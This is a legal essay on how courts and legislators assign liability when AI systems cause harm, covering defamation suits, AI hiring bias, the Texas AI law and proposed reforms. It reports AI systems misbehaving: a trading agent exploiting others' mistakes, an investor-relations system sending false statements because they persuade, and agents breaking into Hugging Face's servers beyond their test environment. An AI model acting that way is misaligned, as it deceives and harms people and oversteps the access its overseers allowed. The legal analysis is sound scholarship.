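Suppose instead that a trading agent learns by trial and error to quote extreme prices whenever competing offers disappear. No line of code contains the price, and perhaps nobody at the developer or the trading firm ever thought about it. If a court asks only what the programmers knew, the firm keeps its windfall unless somebody noticed the behavior. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state counts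 when such a system makes a contract and no human takes part. Mance's test does not require a programmer. The majority's rule also counts knowledge acquired after the programming, so it would still be met if an employee discovered the behavior and left the agent running to profit from other people's mistakes.

### An AI system that misleads investors

The same difficulty arises in criminal law. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI system for all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products are more persuasive, and it sends them without any employee checking them.

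Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to bring about an investment. The company did not know about the statements, and English law generally attributes to a company only what a relevant human did and thought. Prosecutors could still try to prove recklessness, but they would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks this might be difficult if the risk seemed remote.

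Proving recklessness may be less difficult than the paper suggests. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk that statements will be false, not awareness of any particular statement, and the paper describes AI systems as routinely producing false information. A director who let one write to investors unchecked could hardly claim to be unaware of that risk. The claim is more plausible if the company tested the system carefully and found that it almost never made false statements, but then it is also less clear that the company deserves a conviction. The Law Commission similarly argues that people and companies already cause some harms for which nobody is liable, and that a gap in liability therefore needs filling only if it defeats the purpose of the law in question.

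The paper proposed no reforms, but the commission's continuing review of product liability will partly concern AI, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, gave a fuller answer in July 2026. It concluded that existing private law can deal with most harm from AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes its view that a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit "only if" the developer or user intended the falsehood, or was reckless about it, and also intended someone to believe it. No English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf.

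Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that, in the taskforce's view, the person must have known enough about the range of statements the system would make. Investors could therefore receive compensation even if nobody were convicted, provided a manager knew roughly what the system would tell them and did not care whether it was true. Investors can also sue for negligent misstatement, which requires no dishonesty. The taskforce considered only private law, so the Law Commission's question about criminal liability remains open.

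### False accusations

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. No one had accused him of this. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), Cason replied that this would create "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care would protect a developer that knew some errors would remain. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood) by clear and convincing evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he could not do so because he had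 failed to prove even negligence.

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and falsely accuses someone in one of every ten million answers. Its developer can be almost certain that it will make about 100 false accusations tomorrow without knowing what any of them will be. Even accurate statistical knowledge of this kind does not establish actual malice, because actual malice concerns the particular statement.

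*Walters* is a weak precedent on this point. A single trial judge decided it, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that she gave three independent reasons. The other two were that the output was not defamatory in context and that Walters had suffered no damage. The ABA Journal reported that his lawyer told Law.com they were considering their options.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has better evidence of damage. Customers began cancelling contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. There was no such lawsuit. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River should have to prove only negligence, unless the court treats it as a public figure.

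Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* describes how Wolf River tried and failed to correct the results with Google's own tools. If Wolf River can prove that someone at Google received those reports and did nothing, it may not need to rely on Google's general knowledge that AI makes mistakes. A developer can learn of a specific false accusation from the victim's complaint, even though it cannot know about every one in advance.

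A Munich court dealt with a similar case after Google's AI summaries linked two local publishers to scams. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search in February 2026 still produced similar claims after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning. The court found that Google's system had combined several sources into a new answer that went well beyond a list of links. It issued a temporary injunction that treats Google as directly responsible for the claims, UTS (2026) reports. German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault, although damages usually require fault. The developer's state of mind may therefore not matter if the victim mainly wants the accusation removed.

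### Discrimination with and without intent

Under American law, a job applicant who alleges intentional discrimination must prove that the employer acted because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Proof that the employer knew a policy would hurt one group is not enough. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans even though almost all of them were men. The state's legislators knew that the preference would exclude many women, but they had not adopted it for that reason.

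Discriminatory intent is hard to prove when a neural network rejects the applicants. Its developer may have wanted only accurate predictions of who would do well, and nobody can look up what the network was selecting for. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The women's success rate is 12%, which is 60% of the men's rate of 20%. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, American agencies treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can then defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires, and an applicant can respond by showing that a less harmful method would work as well.

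*Mobley v. Workday* is testing this approach. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which employers use to screen applicants, rejected him because of his race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday, though not the employer, could be the employers' legal agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age claim. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that she described the "critical issue" as whether the system had a disparate impact on them.

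In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have taken that view, but Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claim, HR Dive reports. If a higher court sides with Workday, older applicants will have to prove that someone intended to exclude them, and most will have no evidence of that.

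In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. The order does not prevent private lawsuits such as Mobley's, but applicants who bring them have less federal support and must pay for the statistics themselves.

### Breaking into computers

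One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that its user had not authorised it to touch the company's computers. That statement would be close to a confession if a human hacker had written it. But prosecutors cannot charge an agent, so they would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the state of mind the offence requires.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on computer intrusion, creates several offences. One is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Another is intentionally gaining such access and recklessly causing damage, with a lesser version that requires no fault about the damage. A third is knowingly sending a command and intentionally causing damage with it. Recklessness about the consequences of an intrusion can therefore be enough, but the intrusion itself must be intentional. OpenAI intended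 its agents to break into practice programs. On the public evidence, nobody there intended them to enter Hugging Face's servers, so even knowingly taking a serious risk that they would do so would probably not meet the statute's intent requirement.

Under section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who recklessly impairs a computer can be guilty of an offence. The Act treats causing an act as doing it, which might cover launching an agent. But the prosecution must also prove that the person knew the act was unauthorised. A developer that believed its agents could not leave the test environment did not know this, even if the belief was careless.

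Prosecutors might argue instead that the developer deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court said recklessness is not enough. Poor monitoring alone would therefore not qualify, but ordering staff to switch off alerts because they kept revealing break-ins might.

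The agent's sentence about authorisation could still be useful evidence. If an engineer had read it during the attack and let the agents continue, it would help prove what the engineer knew. If nobody read it until afterwards, it suggests only that better monitoring would have caught the attack, which is relevant to negligence. Victims can bring civil claims under the American statute, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face would have to bring such a claim under ordinary negligence law.

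None of these offences fits the storage agent, because the firm had given it permission to delete files.

### Texas chooses intent

Legislators could write new AI rules that avoid these problems, but those in Texas chose not to. The original proposal for the state's AI law resembled the EU's AI Act and placed extensive duties on companies. Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* describes the final version, which the governor signed in June 2025, as an "intent-based liability framework". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

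The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also forbids doing so with intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The Act's definition of AI, like California's, covers systems with implicit objectives, but its prohibitions depend on what people intended.

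A developer might train a companion chatbot to keep users talking, and the chatbot might learn to agree with users who say they want to die. The developer would probably not have broken the Act, because it intended to lengthen conversations, not to encourage suicide. Even if its own tests revealed the danger before release, they would prove only that it knew of the danger, not that it intended the result. A bereaved family could still bring a design-defect claim like Megan Garcia's. The words "sole intent" exclude even more conduct, because a company that violates people's rights partly to make money has two purposes.

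Other provisions favour defendants. Only the state can enforce the prohibitions, and the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. A company that does so and documents it avoids a lawsuit, even if it acted intentionally. Courts must presume that the defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. The state cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, so the penalties might not cover a research model that escapes during testing.

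There is a reasonable argument for limiting the Act to intentional wrongdoing. It would be unfair to penalize a developer $80,000 to $200,000 for an honest mistake that it cannot cure, or to badly damage its reputation by finding that it set out to encourage suicide. But the Act mainly applies to people who build AI for an obviously bad purpose, and ordinary criminal law already covers many of them. For other cases, the Act's most useful provision may be the attorney general's power, after a complaint, to demand a company's performance measures and a list of its system's known limitations. These could be evidence of what the company knew, though knowledge alone is seldom enough for liability under the Act.

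### Three ways to repair the claims

Legislators who want to close these gaps could drop the mental element, apply it to the human decision to deploy the system, or presume it when a company has no records. The table applies each option to the Law Commission's example of the misled investors.

| Repair | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Cost in fairness to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the mental element | The system made a false statement that caused a loss | A company that took every reasonable precaution is still liable |
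| Apply it to the decision to deploy | Someone knew of a serious risk of false statements, or consciously ignored it, when releasing the system or keeping it running | Fairly small, but careful testing creates evidence that a careless competitor never has |
| Presume it without records | The system made a false statement, and the company cannot produce records of its tests, warnings and decisions | An honest company with poor records may lose |

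Removing the need to prove knowledge or intent is easiest to justify when the only consequence is compensation. If the same rule applied to criminal fraud, a company could be convicted of dishonesty for an error it had tried hard to prevent. American employment law makes a similar distinction. Applicants who prove disparate impact under the main federal statute can obtain lost pay and a change of practice, but Congress reserved punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

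A defence of reasonable precautions would soften the rule. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI could be based on the system's false statements, because there may be no employee who lied. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had tested and supervised the system properly.

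Applying the mental element to the decision to deploy an AI system stays closest to ordinary ideas of blame, because the court considers what people knew and did. The court need not require them to have predicted a particular act. In *Quoine*, the majority thought it enough for a programmer to have foreseen the *type* of mistake, since "programmers are not expected to be prophets". A legislature could take the same approach to computer intrusion by making it a crime to run an agent while consciously disregarding a serious risk that it will break into other people's systems.

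This repair rewards ignorance. If a developer runs 10,000 tests, finds 50 attempted break-ins and releases the agent anyway, the test results are evidence of its recklessness, whereas a developer that runs no tests may honestly say that it did not know of the risk. A separate legal duty to test would reduce this advantage, because a developer that ran no tests would at least be liable for breaching that duty.

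A presumption of knowledge addresses the same problem more directly, since a company would gain nothing by keeping no records. Suppose 100 companies cannot produce their test results after a harm, and 70 knew about the danger while 30 were merely disorganised. A court that presumed knowledge would be wrong about 30 of them. That error rate might be tolerable under the civil standard of proof, but it would be indefensible in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that judges may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of an act. This also rules out Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent in American criminal trials.

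Even in civil cases, an American federal judge cannot tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that should have kept it unless there is a finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A broader presumption would be fairer if it applied only to records that the law already required the company to keep, and only to records of what people did, such as test results, complaints and the reasons for releasing the system. Requiring a company to produce a record of the model's own intentions would be unfair, since no developer can yet make one.

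The right fix therefore depends on the legal consequence. The investors should get their money back without proving that anyone at the company was dishonest. If the company destroyed test results it was legally required to keep, a civil court should be able to presume that the results showed the danger. But to convict a manager of fraud, a prosecutor should have to prove what the manager knew or what risk the manager consciously took, even though this means prosecutions will sometimes fail.
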